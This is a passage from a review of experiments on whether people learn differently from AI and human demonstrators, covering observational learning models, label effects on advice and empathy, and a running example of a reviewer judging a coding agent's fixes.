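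Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people in the United States for four experiments. The model's predictions of how long participants would watch scored 0.89 for agreement with their actual behavior, where 1 is perfect agreement. Versions that ignored the characters' goals, the cost of watching, or both scored no higher than 0.21. The researchers had fixed the model's settings in advance, which makes the fit more impressive. People watched more than the model predicted, perhaps from curiosity or caution.

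In the fourth experiment, players chose whether to watch an expert that knew where the amulet was or a novice that did not, and they knew which was which. On a map with few wizards, where the novice stood close to one, players watched the novice, because its next move after talking to the wizard showed whether it had found the amulet. On a map with many wizards, the same move ruled out only one of them, and players watched the expert instead.

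Ying and colleagues use this to argue against fixed rules such as "copy the successful". On their account, people track how much they can learn about their own goal from a demonstrator's behaviour, and expertise matters only when it makes that behaviour more informative. This usefully amends the competence account, because an overseer might have good reason to study a weak agent closely while copying nothing it does. So the time someone spends reading an AI's trajectory is a poor measure of how much weight they give to its choices.

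Information had no reliable effect on the choice of partner in Melbourne, but the task there differed from the treasure game. In Melbourne, the partner and the observer wanted the same thing, so following a good partner was nearly enough. In the treasure game, the characters often wanted a different chest from the player, so a player who copied them could end up at the wrong one. None of the four experiments compared human-controlled characters with computer-controlled ones.

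### Social habits applied to machines

The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gave the second position its best-known name, the media equation. It holds that people respond without reflection to computers and other media much as they respond to other people, even if they don't believe the machine has a mind. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, describe the associated research tradition, "computers are social actors", as concerned with unconscious reactions to humanlike cues. They also discuss the social heuristics hypothesis as a possible mechanism. According to this hypothesis, cooperation is often an automatic response that people have generalised from everyday life, and they may extend it to artificial partners unless something makes them stop and think.

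On this view, a reviewer who has spent years picking up tricks from colleagues will pick them up from a coding agent in the same way, though they may say they trust it less if asked. The gaze experiment by Hechler and colleagues fits this well, since people expected less of the AI version but responded to it in much the same way.

The proposed mechanism also limits where the view applies. A reviewer's job is to stop and think, so habits that govern casual behaviour may weaken when an overseer learns from an agent.

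A more direct objection is that some social habits don't seem to carry over to algorithms. People tend to put more trust in those who agree with them. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) tested for this habit in 493 online workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Participants gave an answer, saw an algorithm's prediction and could then revise their answer. On ten hard cases, the researchers had the algorithm agree with the participant's first answer once, five times or nine times.

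More agreement hardly changed how much people relied on the algorithm later. Reliance rose slightly from the lowest level of agreement to the middle one, and only among participants who never learned what had happened to the defendants. Agreement made those participants more confident in their own predictions. Fogliato and colleagues warn against assuming that findings about relations between people apply to algorithms. They cite work on reciprocity by Mahmoodi and others, in which people were more open to influence from a partner who had been open to theirs. The effect disappeared when people believed the partner was a computer.

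Fogliato and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so they can't show that agreement from a person would have counted for more in the same task. One of their results fits the competence account better than either rival. Participants who had learned the outcomes in the first half of the study relied on the algorithm less in the second half. In the group that agreed with it least, 66% of predictions matched the algorithm's, compared with 76% among participants who had seen no outcomes. Both algorithms were right about two-thirds of the time when the researchers tested them on a large set of cases, and participants may have expected them to do better.

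### Failing to find a difference

Supporters of the second view can cite several experiments in which a human and a machine had statistically indistinguishable effects. *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency* (Khalighinejad, Bahrami and colleagues, 2016) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. It measured this feeling through a bias in how people perceive time. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the press as later and the tone as earlier than they really were.

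In an experiment at University College London, participants chose between two keys, one of which was more likely to produce a rewarded tone. They took turns with either another person or a robotic hand. For half of each group, a barrier hid the partner's actions. Participants who could see their partner's key presses judged their own presses as increasingly close in time to the tone over successive trials. The researchers found no significant difference between watching a person and a robotic hand, and concluded that the effect is not specific to human agents.

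But there were only about 16 people in each of the four groups. With a human partner, the shift grew by 1.9 ms per trial when participants could see the partner and shrank by 0.9 ms when they couldn't, a difference of 2.8 ms. With the robotic hand, it grew by 1.0 ms and 0.2 ms, a difference of 0.8 ms. Watching a person had more than three times the effect of watching a robot in this sample. Based on the reported standard errors, the extra effect of a human partner could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 4.2 ms per trial, a range compatible with both no human advantage and a very large one. The test of whether watching mattered more with a person gave p = 0.07.

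The robot was also unusual for a machine. It had a humanlike hand, which a hidden experimenter controlled with a glove, and participants were told that it made its own decisions and sometimes made mistakes. Khalighinejad and colleagues think people may have treated it as an intentional agent for these reasons. Participants also shared a keypad with the human partner but not with the robot, so the conditions differed in more than the partner's identity. Finally, a change in people's sense of their own agency is different from learning which key to press.

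Research on children measures copying directly. Overimitation is the close reproduction of a whole sequence of actions, including steps that plainly do nothing. In the usual test, an adult taps a box several times before opening a flap to get at a toy, and the child often taps too. Because the tapping has no effect on the result, copying it is a very pure form of action-based learning. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, review studies that replaced the unfamiliar adult with parents, teachers, puppets or robots. Children copied familiar demonstrators more in some studies and unfamiliar or non-human ones more in others.

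This inconsistency doesn't fit the idea that children always copy machines less, but it doesn't show that identity is irrelevant either. Marin and colleagues think that children's copying depends on their relationship with the demonstrator and their assumptions about it. They also describe differences in method that could produce conflicting results. Researchers often score only whether a child copied an action, so a child who taps once gets the same score as one who taps exactly three times. They seldom report how long the demonstrator chatted with the child beforehand, and studies differ in whether the child can expect to keep the toy. Because of such details, one laboratory could find that children copy a robot more than an adult, and another could find the opposite.

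Showing that two things are nearly equal requires a separate test. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Mutzner and colleagues ran such a test on 236 online participants. In each group, three people and a computer-controlled player each received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and was split equally among the four players, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed. The computer-controlled player always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. About half the groups believed it was human, and the others knew it was an AI.

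Groups with a member labelled "AI" contributed 0.4 tokens less per person than groups with a member labelled "human". The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more, within the 5-token margin the researchers had set, though they had not preregistered this test. A modest effect of the label could still fit within that margin, because 5 tokens is about an eighth of what people typically gave.

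A bigger limitation for studying how people learn from actions is that participants saw only the group's total, never what the fourth player gave. Their contributions did not differ significantly even when the fourth player gave everything rather than nothing. Because the fourth player's behaviour had so little effect, the experiment could hardly show whether people gave it less weight because it came from an AI. Mutzner and colleagues similarly call the equivalence "bounded" and suggest that label effects might return if people could see each member's actions. They also report that Makovi and others found less cooperation, a "machine penalty", when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

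A finding of no difference can also result from two effects that cancel out. A reviewer might copy an AI less because it seems unlike a person, but more because they think it is the better programmer. If the two effects are the same size, the action learning rates for the AI and the human will match, and both the discount account and the competence account will look wrong even though each is partly right.

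### Predictions that separate the three views

To tell the views apart, an experimenter has to vary observers' beliefs about both the demonstrator's ability and its identity, while keeping its choices and results the same. The table gives each view's prediction for the action learning rate.

| Situation | Action discount | Competence | Social habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers know only the label | Lower for the AI | Higher for whichever they expect to be better | About the same |
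| Observers believe that both are equally good | Still lower for the AI | The same | The same |
| The AI behaves more sociably but no more skilfully | Moves toward the human rate, if the AI now seems more like a person | No change, unless observers mistake sociability for skill | Rises as much as it would for a sociable human |

The first row separates the competence account from social habit only if people expect the AI and the human to differ in ability, so the experimenter should ask what they expect before the first trial. The second row is the main test of the discount, and it depends on observers believing that the AI and the human are equally able. Telling them so may not be enough. In the Stockholm experiment, a short description changed how people rated demonstrators whose choices were all random.

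The outcome learning rate is less useful for choosing between these views. The action discount leaves it unchanged, and so does the simplest version of the competence account. But the earlier experiment by Selbing and colleagues suggested that people pay more attention to demonstrators they think are competent, so a belief about competence could change the outcome learning rate too.

Another test is whether people copy an AI more or less as they gain experience with it. If they start out overrating it, they should copy it less as they discover how ordinary it is. In the worked example, 20 mediocre choices cut the action learning rate that the AI deserved from 0.60 to 0.33. But the same 20 choices could lead people to copy the AI more if they had discounted it at first because it seemed alien, since the choices could make it more familiar.

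## Whether the label alone changes learning when the behaviour is the same

Suppose two reviewers read the same trajectory, in which the loading code changes and the tests then pass. One believes a colleague did the work, and the other believes an AI agent did. If, across many reviewers and fixes, those who believe an AI agent did the work are slower to adopt the fix themselves, the belief must be the cause, because both groups saw the same behaviour.

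A laboratory version could use a bandit game. Every participant watches the same program-generated sequence of choices and results while also making their own choices. Half believe a person made the choices they watch, and half believe an AI did. The results are visible in only some rounds.

The researcher then has to separate the two kinds of learning, and could do so with the fullest model in *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* The model gives each of three options a value, which starts at 1/2 and moves with the demonstrator's rewards at a learning rate α. It also gives each option an action tendency, which starts at 1/3 and moves with the demonstrator's choices at a learning rate κ. A computer searches for the pair of learning rates that makes a participant's own choices most probable under the model. An action discount would make the fit clearly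 worse when the model has to use a single κ for both labels, but not when it has to use a single α.

Selbing and colleagues made this kind of comparison by describing the same random choices as coming from good or bad learners. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that does this with the labels "human" and "AI". The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses a task that would suit an experiment on whether the label alone changes learning, but the study is about whether strategies that machines discover can spread among people. Participants picked one of five demonstrators, watched its moves, and then practised the same moves without earning points. The best strategy involved deliberately accepting losses, so someone who copied would pick up losing moves that someone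 who learned only from each immediate result would reject.

The experiments that compare labels mostly measure something other than learning which option gives better outcomes. None of those below estimates an outcome learning rate, so they can't show whether a label changes how people learn from outcomes. The closest evidence comes from *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), in which participants responded most strongly to identical records of success when the records were attributed to a human forecaster.

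### Predicting a computer without being moved by it

An experiment on empathy gives the clearest sign of an action discount. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), young women at Peking University watched videos of other women receiving painful or painless electrical stimulation and rated how they felt while watching, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (extremely bad).

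After 30 of these ratings, they completed 48 trials with demonstrators. On each trial, participants watched a video, predicted the demonstrator's rating of it, and then saw that rating. They then watched a video of the same recipient and gave their own rating. An algorithm generated all the demonstrators' ratings. For about half the participants, it rated the painful videos consistently higher than the participants had at the start, and for the others consistently lower.

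In the first study, 52 participants lay in a brain scanner and believed the ratings came from two women they had briefly met. The participants' own ratings moved toward the women's, and the shift persisted when they watched a new recipient without seeing anyone else's ratings. In the non-social control study, another 56 women did the same task, but the experimenters told them two computers had generated the ratings.

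Zhou and colleagues modelled the learning in two steps. The first is how the participant learns to predict the demonstrator:

P ← P + α(D − P)

This has the same form as the earlier rules, with P as the rating she expects and D as the rating she then sees. Here α is the rate at which she learns to predict the demonstrator's ratings, not the outcome learning rate. The second step is how those errors change her own response. In simplified form:

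E = E₀ + W × S

E is her own rating, E₀ is her average rating before she saw any demonstrators, and S is the sum of past prediction errors, with older errors counting for less. The weight W sets how far these errors move her rating. The full model had separate weights for positive and negative errors, and for each half of the session.

Suppose she expects a rating of 50 and sees 70, an error of 20. With α at 0.3, her next prediction rises to 56. If W is 0.2, the error adds 4 points to her own rating, and if W is 0.1, it adds 2. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people with the same α can learn to predict a demonstrator equally fast and still be influenced by different amounts because their W differs.

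In the control study, participants learned to predict the computers' ratings. How their predictions changed over the trials did not differ detectably from that in the human study (p = 0.64), but prediction errors changed participants' own ratings less when the ratings they were predicting came from computers (p = 0.021).

Burke and colleagues' action rule cannot represent this result, because its A stands for both the observer's prediction and their own choice. If a label affects only the step from prediction to choice, a reviewer might know exactly what a coding agent will do next and still not adopt its habits. An experimenter who tested only the reviewer's predictions would conclude that the label made no difference.

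The control study also helps rule out the explanation that the human demonstrators influenced participants simply because seeing high numbers can pull people's own numbers upward. The computers showed equally high numbers and had less effect. In the scanner study, participants' scores on questionnaires about conformity and the wish to look good did not predict how far their ratings moved.

The comparison between human and computer demonstrators is weaker than it would be in a single randomised experiment, because Zhou and colleagues recruited the samples one after another. The test also compares the computer group with the group in the scanner, who had met their supposed demonstrators. The scanner probably doesn't explain the difference. In a third study, 52 women sat alone in an ordinary laboratory room, and their supposed demonstrators were other participants. Prediction errors changed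 these women's ratings about as much as in the scanner group. Meeting the demonstrators, or knowing that they were nearby, could still have contributed to the difference.

A computer doesn't feel bad when it sees someone in pain, so its empathy rating is no evidence of how bad a person ought to feel. On the competence account, too, people should therefore give the rating little weight. The result fits both that account and the argument from likeness, but it counts against the idea that people apply their social habits to machines unchanged. The result may not extend to coding, where a machine's choice can be good evidence about which fix works.

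### More influence for an answer labelled "AI"

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closer to the design described above because it varied the label and the behaviour separately. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but an initial group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" about 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group.

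New participants first judged 150 sets of faces alone. They then judged 300 more, and each time they saw the answer of an "associate" and could change their own. The associate's answers came from either the network or the people who had studied the first group's answers. Each source was labelled as an AI for some participants and as a person for others, with 50 participants in each of the four conditions.

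Glickman and Sharot measured how often participants changed an answer when the associate disagreed, and whether participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the associate's answer to the same faces, became more biased. The second measure is closer to action-based learning because participants could not copy an answer they had not yet seen. The last column below shows how much the share of "more sad" first answers rose from when participants answered alone.

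| Source of the answers | Label | Answers changed after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

People changed their answers almost three times as often when human answers carried the AI label as when they carried the human label. The true source of the answers had a much smaller effect than the label, though it was also significant.

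The learned bias depended more on the true source of the answers than on the label. Averaged over the whole session, the label had no significant effect, but its effect grew over time (p = 0.026 for the interaction). Among people who saw the network's answers, the two label groups started at almost the same point. In the final block, 61.4% of first answers were "more sad" under the AI label, compared with 55.3% under the human label.

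This result is the opposite of an action discount. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational for people to learn an AI's bias if they think the AI is better than a human at the task, and the competence account also predicts that they will. That belief could still hide a smaller discount based on likeness, because no condition presented the person and the AI as equally accurate.

The bias may also have grown for some reason other than the label directly affecting learning. People who switched more often gave "more sad" as their final answer more often, and this repetition could have made them readier to say it again. As in the empathy research, Glickman and Sharot recruited new groups for the swapped-label conditions after running the others, so chance differences between the groups are harder to rule out.

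Another of their experiments suggests that people misjudge how much they have learned from an AI. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm in turn. They always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. The accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, and the biased one shifted them toward its error by a similar amount on a standardised scale. But participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. The experiment had no human label, so it doesn't test the discount itself. Still, a survey that asks reviewers how much they have learned from an agent could miss the bad habits they picked up from it.

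### Watching choices without having to answer

In most of the experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another agent choose which of two speckled images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. They gave no answers of their own, so they had no disagreement to settle with the agent, which might otherwise be a reason to follow an AI's answer. The agent was supposedly another participant in some blocks and a robot in others, but the same rules generated its accuracy and response times in both.

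In the first experiment, the 113 participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They attributed more confidence to fast and correct choices, but the label also made a difference. The gap was especially large at the start for participants who had watched the person first, so some of it may have come from comparing the two agents. A reviewer who works with a single agent would have less occasion to make that comparison.

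In their first experiment, Colombatto and Fleming modelled the agent's choices and response times on those of real people. The label had an effect in the same direction when they modelled the choices on a neural network instead, when they called the agent a "computer algorithm" rather than a robot, and when it answered questions about the populations of countries. The label had no significant effect when the agent had to identify emotions in faces.

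Their last experiment shows how beliefs about ability can produce such a difference even when both agents are algorithms. Participants watched two algorithms make choices and learned whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the second phase, both were right about 65% of the time, and participants no longer saw which choices were correct. Participants still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had done better in the first phase.

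An observer who thinks a choice was confident has a reason to treat it as stronger evidence, which would raise κ. These experiments don't establish that people do this, because most of them measured how the choice looked, not what the observer chose afterwards. In the one exception, 52 participants made a choice, saw the choice of a person or an algorithm, and could then change their own. The results also favoured the algorithm, but the experiment measured advice-taking.

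### The same advice under two labels

Most studies that give people identical information under different labels use advice. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or was "the average guess of 5000 other people".

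Their measure was weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. This weight is calculated like a learning rate, with the advice in place of the observed result. But it only measures how much someone revises one answer, not how they will judge the next photograph.

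In the first experiment, each participant saw only one label, and the advice was always correct. Participants gave the advice 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. In the second experiment, 514 participants received both kinds of advice, and the algorithm's average advantage was 0.07. Its advantage was almost 0.04 larger on hard photographs than on easy ones in all three experiments, and in the second it was not significant on easy ones. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

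In the third experiment, half of the advice gave double the correct number. Participants gave this advice less weight, by 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. The AI label therefore did not simply make people more willing to follow advice. They may have expected more of the algorithm and reacted more strongly when its number looked wrong.

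These labels differ in more than whether the source is human. One describes a single trained system and the other an average of thousands of guesses by untrained people. Observers could use either label to judge how accurate the source is likely to be, so the competence account can explain the whole pattern. A supporter of the action discount could also object that this was a poor test of likeness, because an average has no body or mind for the observer to identify with.

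The kind of task may determine which label has more influence. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* reports research by Riva and colleagues, who expected an AI to have more influence than a person when people had to count something, and less when they had to attribute meaning. The results of the counting task matched their prediction. The pattern also fits the other experiments in this section fairly well, since the AI label helped with estimating crowds and finding patterns, made no significant difference for recognising emotions, and was associated with less influence on how people felt. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces fits less easily because it also concerned emotions, though averaging twelve faces in half a second may have seemed more like measurement than understanding feelings.

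Advice and observed action can affect people differently, even when they contain the same information. If a coding agent finishes by recommending that the reviewer merge its change, that is advice, and the reviewer can accept it without learning how to handle the next incomplete record. The agent's change to the loading code is an action, and the reviewer has to work out for themselves whether it is worth imitating. Advice also raises the question of who will take the blame if it is wrong, which could make people more or less willing to follow an AI for reasons unrelated to learning.

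Bogert and colleagues' first experiment hints that a label can make people follow advice more without learning more from it. All the advice was correct, and people gave it more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when it was labelled as a crowd's. Yet the people who saw the algorithm label made first guesses of their own that were no more accurate, although they were more confident in them and spent slightly less time on them. This is weak evidence about learning, because the researchers made these comparisons to check that the groups were equivalent. Glickman and Sharot found a similar pattern, in which the label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers and a smaller, slower effect on their later judgements. Experiments on advice probably overstate how much a label would change what an observer learns from an agent's actions.

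| Study | Held constant | Measure | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Task and the rule that generated the ratings | Learning to predict the demonstrator | No detectable difference |
| Zhou and colleagues | Task and the rule that generated the ratings | Change in one's own empathy ratings | Weaker for the computer |
| Glickman and Sharot | Source of the answers | Changing an answer after disagreement | Stronger for the AI label |
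| Glickman and Sharot | Source of the answers | Bias in later first answers | No significant average difference, but faster growth for the AI label |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Rules that generated the observed behaviour | Confidence attributed to the agent | Higher for the AI label, except in judgements of emotion |
| Bogert and colleagues | Advice | Weight on advice | Higher for the algorithm label, especially on hard questions |
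| Riva and colleagues, as reported by PsyPost | Objective task | Conformity | Stronger for the AI |

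## Whether seeing results makes up for discounted actions

When people give less weight to an AI's choices, as they did in the empathy task, they can still learn from its results. The earlier example assumed that a reviewer learns from test results at the same rate whether a person or an AI wrote the fix. If so, enough good results should persuade the reviewer to accept a good fix, even though they give less weight to the AI's choice of it.

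How many results that takes depends on how the reviewer combines the action tendency, A, with the value, Q, and the update rules don't specify this. The simplest assumption is that the reviewer's preference for the loading fix is the mean of A and Q, or A alone if the reviewer sees no results. The invented learning rates are still 0.3 for a human's choice, 0.1 for an AI's choice, and 0.2 for a result from either.

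| What the reviewer has seen | A | Q | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human choice, tests pass | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| One AI choice, tests pass | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Two AI choices, tests pass both times | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| One human choice, no results | 0.65 | – | 0.65 |
| Three AI choices, no results | 0.64 | – | 0.64 |
| Four AI choices, no results | 0.67 | – | 0.67 |

When the reviewer can see results, two successful AI choices outweigh one successful human choice. A reviewer in the position that Collette and colleagues studied, who sees another agent's actions but not its rewards, needs four AI choices to outweigh one human choice. (The preferences without results look high only because they leave out Q. Averaging in an unchanged value of 0.5 would lower them all, but the AI would still need four choices.)

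Seeing results only partly makes up for the discounting. Results bring a reviewer who discounts the agent's choices to the good fix sooner, but a reviewer who saw the same successes and thought a person was responsible for them would still be ahead. The gap between them is 5 percentage points after one choice, about 11 after five and 3 after twenty. Each gap is half what it would be if neither reviewer saw results, because the mean gives choices half the weight. If both reviewers ignored the choices once they had the results, there would be no gap.

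Real observers seem to give more weight to results, as participants did in the Cambridge bandit experiment. Kang and colleagues' brain-stimulation experiment also hints at compensation, but participants in both experiments believed the demonstrators were human.

### One unlucky result

Results can also mislead. Suppose the loading fix is the better option, but the tests fail the first time for an unrelated reason, such as a server being down. The value drops to 0.40 whoever made the choice. The reviewer who believes a person made it ends up with a preference of (0.65 + 0.40)/2 = 0.53 and still leans toward the fix. The reviewer who believes an AI made it ends up at (0.55 + 0.40)/2 = 0.48 and now leans toward the alternative. Someone who discounts actions has less evidence to offset a misleading result, so one unlucky failure can turn them away from a good option.

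The error may also last. Bolenz and colleagues explain that people can correct a value they learned by watching once they act on it and experience the result. A reviewer at 0.48 who follows their preference uses the other fix, so they never get that correction. If they keep watching and the AI's next attempt succeeds, their preference recovers to 0.56.

Turning away is not always a mistake, though. Suppose that the better fix passes the tests 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, and that the demonstrator picks the better fix with probability p. After one choice and one failure, the chance that the demonstrator picked the better fix is

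0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p))

After a single failure, the probability that the fix is right is 0.27 if the demonstrator is right 6 times in 10, exactly 0.5 if it is right 8 times in 10, and 0.69 if it is right 9 times in 10. So the reviewer should abandon the fix after one failure unless the demonstrator is right more than 80% of the time. Discounting the AI's actions does harm here only if the AI is very good or the tests are much less reliable than in this example.

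### Learning from results when the choices mean nothing

An experimenter can isolate learning from outcomes by making a machine's choices uninformative. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* (2015) describes a reward game in which participants watched a computer player on alternate trials. The experimenters told them that they could learn from the results of the computer's choices, but that it chose entirely at random, which gave participants who believed this no reason to copy it.

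Participants still used the computer's results, and its most recent reward influenced their next choice more than older rewards did. This was true of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and of both comparison groups, but the patients used the results less. Burke and colleagues' scans had also implicated this region, and the patients' difficulty suggests that people need it to learn from someone else's results.

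In *The involvement of model-based but not model-free learning signals*, Dunne, D'Souza and O'Doherty (2016) had participants play a bandit game in a brain scanner, learning partly from their own experience and partly by observing outcomes that did not follow from anyone's free choice. During both kinds of learning, a network of frontal and parietal regions responded to surprises about what had happened. Researchers associate this signal with model-based learning, in which a person learns how the options work. The study did not find the same evidence during observation for model-free learning, which strengthens whatever brought a reward. People watching an agent's results may therefore treat them more as facts about the task than as rewards.

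Both experiments show that people can learn from outcomes without a demonstrator whose judgement they respect. This suggests that seeing results could make up for discounted actions, since an observer who dismisses an AI's choices can still use its results. But neither experiment compared a machine with a demonstrator that observers believed was human, so the learning rate for outcomes could still be lower for the machine.

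A conference abstract gives one reason to suspect that people learn less than they could from the results of an AI's choices. In *Agency and Adaptation*, Kaiser, Giersiepen and colleagues had 141 people play an online game for money alongside an AI avatar. Sometimes the participant chose and sometimes the AI did. Participants were more inclined to stick with an option that had won and drop one that had lost after their own choices than after the AI's, regardless of who received the money. However, the experiment had no second human player, and people may respond the same way to anyone else's choices.

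### The same record from a person, an AI or dice

Herold and colleagues came closest to testing whether an agent's identity changes how people respond to its results. They recruited 900 people online in April and May 2025 and analysed 810 of them, after dropping the fastest 5% and the slowest 5% as planned. Each participant saw 24 records, each a row of eight successes and failures, and decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but depending on their group, they believed the records came from an AI model predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, a person making the same kind of prediction, or dice.

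Every record had a mirror image with the successes and failures swapped, so Herold and colleagues could measure how much more often each participant counted on success after a mostly successful record than after its mirror image. The difference averaged 0.61 for human forecasters, 0.56 for the AI and 0.30 for dice.

The difference between the AI and dice is clear, but the difference between the AI and the human is not. When Herold and colleagues compared participants' average reactions, they found no significant difference between the human and AI groups (p ≈ 0.19). A regression on all 19,440 decisions did find one (p < 0.001). The regression allowed for some participants being more optimistic than others, but not for some reacting more strongly to success. If participants do differ in that way, the regression makes the gap look more certain than it is.

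Nearly two-thirds of the gap in the regression came from records of mostly failures. After seeing these, people were more willing to count on the AI than on the human, but after records of mostly successes they were slightly more willing to count on the human. The AI label did not make people more pessimistic overall, since the typical participant in every group counted on success in 12 of the 24 records.

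If this difference carried over directly to the outcome learning rate, a reaction of 0.56 instead of 0.61 would lower the rate for an AI from 0.20 to about 0.18. In the example, two successful AI choices would still outweigh one successful human choice, though only by 0.631 to 0.625. The rate would have to fall below about 0.17 before the AI needed a third success. So a difference of this size, even if real, would hardly reduce how much seeing results makes up for discounted actions.

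But Herold and colleagues did not measure an outcome learning rate. Their participants judged whether a forecaster would be right again, not which of two options was better. Each forecast in a record concerned a different, randomly chosen stock, so participants could not learn from the successes which share to buy. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a coding agent successfully repair eight unrelated programs learns something about the agent, but not whether the loading fix is the right response to a missing postcode. The reverse was true of the computer player that chose at random. Observers could learn from its results which option paid, but had no reason to think its next choice would be good.

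An observer's opinion of a demonstrator still affects whether seeing results makes up for discounted actions, because it affects how much they copy the demonstrator. If a good record raises people's opinion of a human slightly faster than their opinion of an AI, seeing results could preserve or even widen the gap in how much people copy the two, even if people learn equally well from either one's results which fix works.

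Herold and colleagues then told participants how many of their own 24 decisions had been correct, and let them choose an AI's or a human's record for one last round. The researchers had selected which real ninth outcomes to use so that the most common answers would be mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the rest. In the AI group, 65% chose the AI again after good feedback and 47% after bad. In the human group, 25% chose a human again after good feedback and 12% after bad. The effect of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, so feedback did not detectably change how much people relied on AI relative to humans.

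The study was a weak test of whether seeing results changes reliance, because participants received feedback on their own judgement, not on the forecasters' accuracy. The large majority who switched from the human to the AI is also hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines, though some may just have been curious.

### A robot that announces its own results

*A mini imitation game* (Xu, 2023) measured copying directly. The 128 participants, from a large American university, sorted four items (green plants, plush toys, plastic bags and hair dye bottles) into recycling categories. They then watched a small humanoid robot, NAO, sort symbolic versions of the same items, and made their final decisions afterwards. After each action, the robot described good consequences (such as saving energy) in some groups, bad ones (such as harm to workers' health) in others, and none in the rest.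 Copying scores ranged from 0, for participants who changed none of the answers that differed from the robot's, to 10, for those who changed all of them to match.

Participants copied the robot a lot, averaging 6.9 on this scale. Good consequences and silence both led to more copying than bad consequences did, but only indirectly. They made the robot's sorting seem more beneficial, which was associated with a stronger intention to follow the robot and, through that, more copying. Xu estimated these effects at 0.18 points for good consequences and 0.17 for silence, so each raised the share of disagreements in which participants copied the robot by less than two percentage points.

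Saying nothing about consequences probably worked nearly as well as describing good ones because participants assumed the robot was right. They rated the influence of its sorting at 4.51 out of 5 when it said nothing about consequences, 4.60 when it described good ones, and 4.26 when it described bad ones. The reviewer in the earlier example, by contrast, starts with no opinion about the fix.

Xu also concludes that when the robot stated good results, participants could learn from it without seeing it as a social being, but when it stated none, they were reluctant to copy it unless they felt they were with an intelligent being. This fits the idea of compensation very well. If Xu is right, likeness would matter most where people can't see results.

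The evidence for this is weak. The path to copying through a sense of social presence appeared both with good results and with no results, and its estimated effect was only 0.02 points in each case. Good results differed by adding a path that bypassed social presence, but the confidence interval for that path began at 0.0002, barely above zero. Xu measured these feelings in a questionnaire after the final sorting decisions and did not vary them experimentally, so people may have rated the robot more warmly because they had already followed it.

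Participants also learned about the robot's results only from the robot itself. They saw no energy saved and no workers harmed, which Xu acknowledges as a limitation. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work is in a similar position when its summary says "all tests now pass", because they can learn from that result only if they trust the agent. Seeing results can make up for discounted actions only if the observer can check those results independently. Otherwise, observers who doubt the agent will doubt its results too. Finally, the experiment had no human demonstrator, so it can't show whether stated results matter more for a robot than for a person.

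### Copying moves that lose points

Two experiments on how solutions spread from machines to people show how seeing results can affect copying when the machine's actions look wrong. Participants in both were not told whether a demonstrator was a human or a machine, so any reluctance to copy had to come from the moves themselves rather than from being told that a machine made them.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people looked for routes through networks of six nodes. Each of a route's eight moves earned or lost points, and the biggest loss was 100. People tend to stop considering a route once it includes a large loss, even if larger gains would follow. In each chain of eight players, every player saw the previous player's score and an animation of their moves before choosing a route. In half of the chains,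 the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had tuned it to score about as well as people on average but to be more willing to accept large losses early on.

In the networks where avoiding losses lowered the total score, people who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. The next person in the chain scored about 13 points more, which was not significant, and there was no sign of a benefit after that. An exploratory analysis suggests this may be because people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with the same score. In the all-human chains, people also copied a solution less if it included more large losses.

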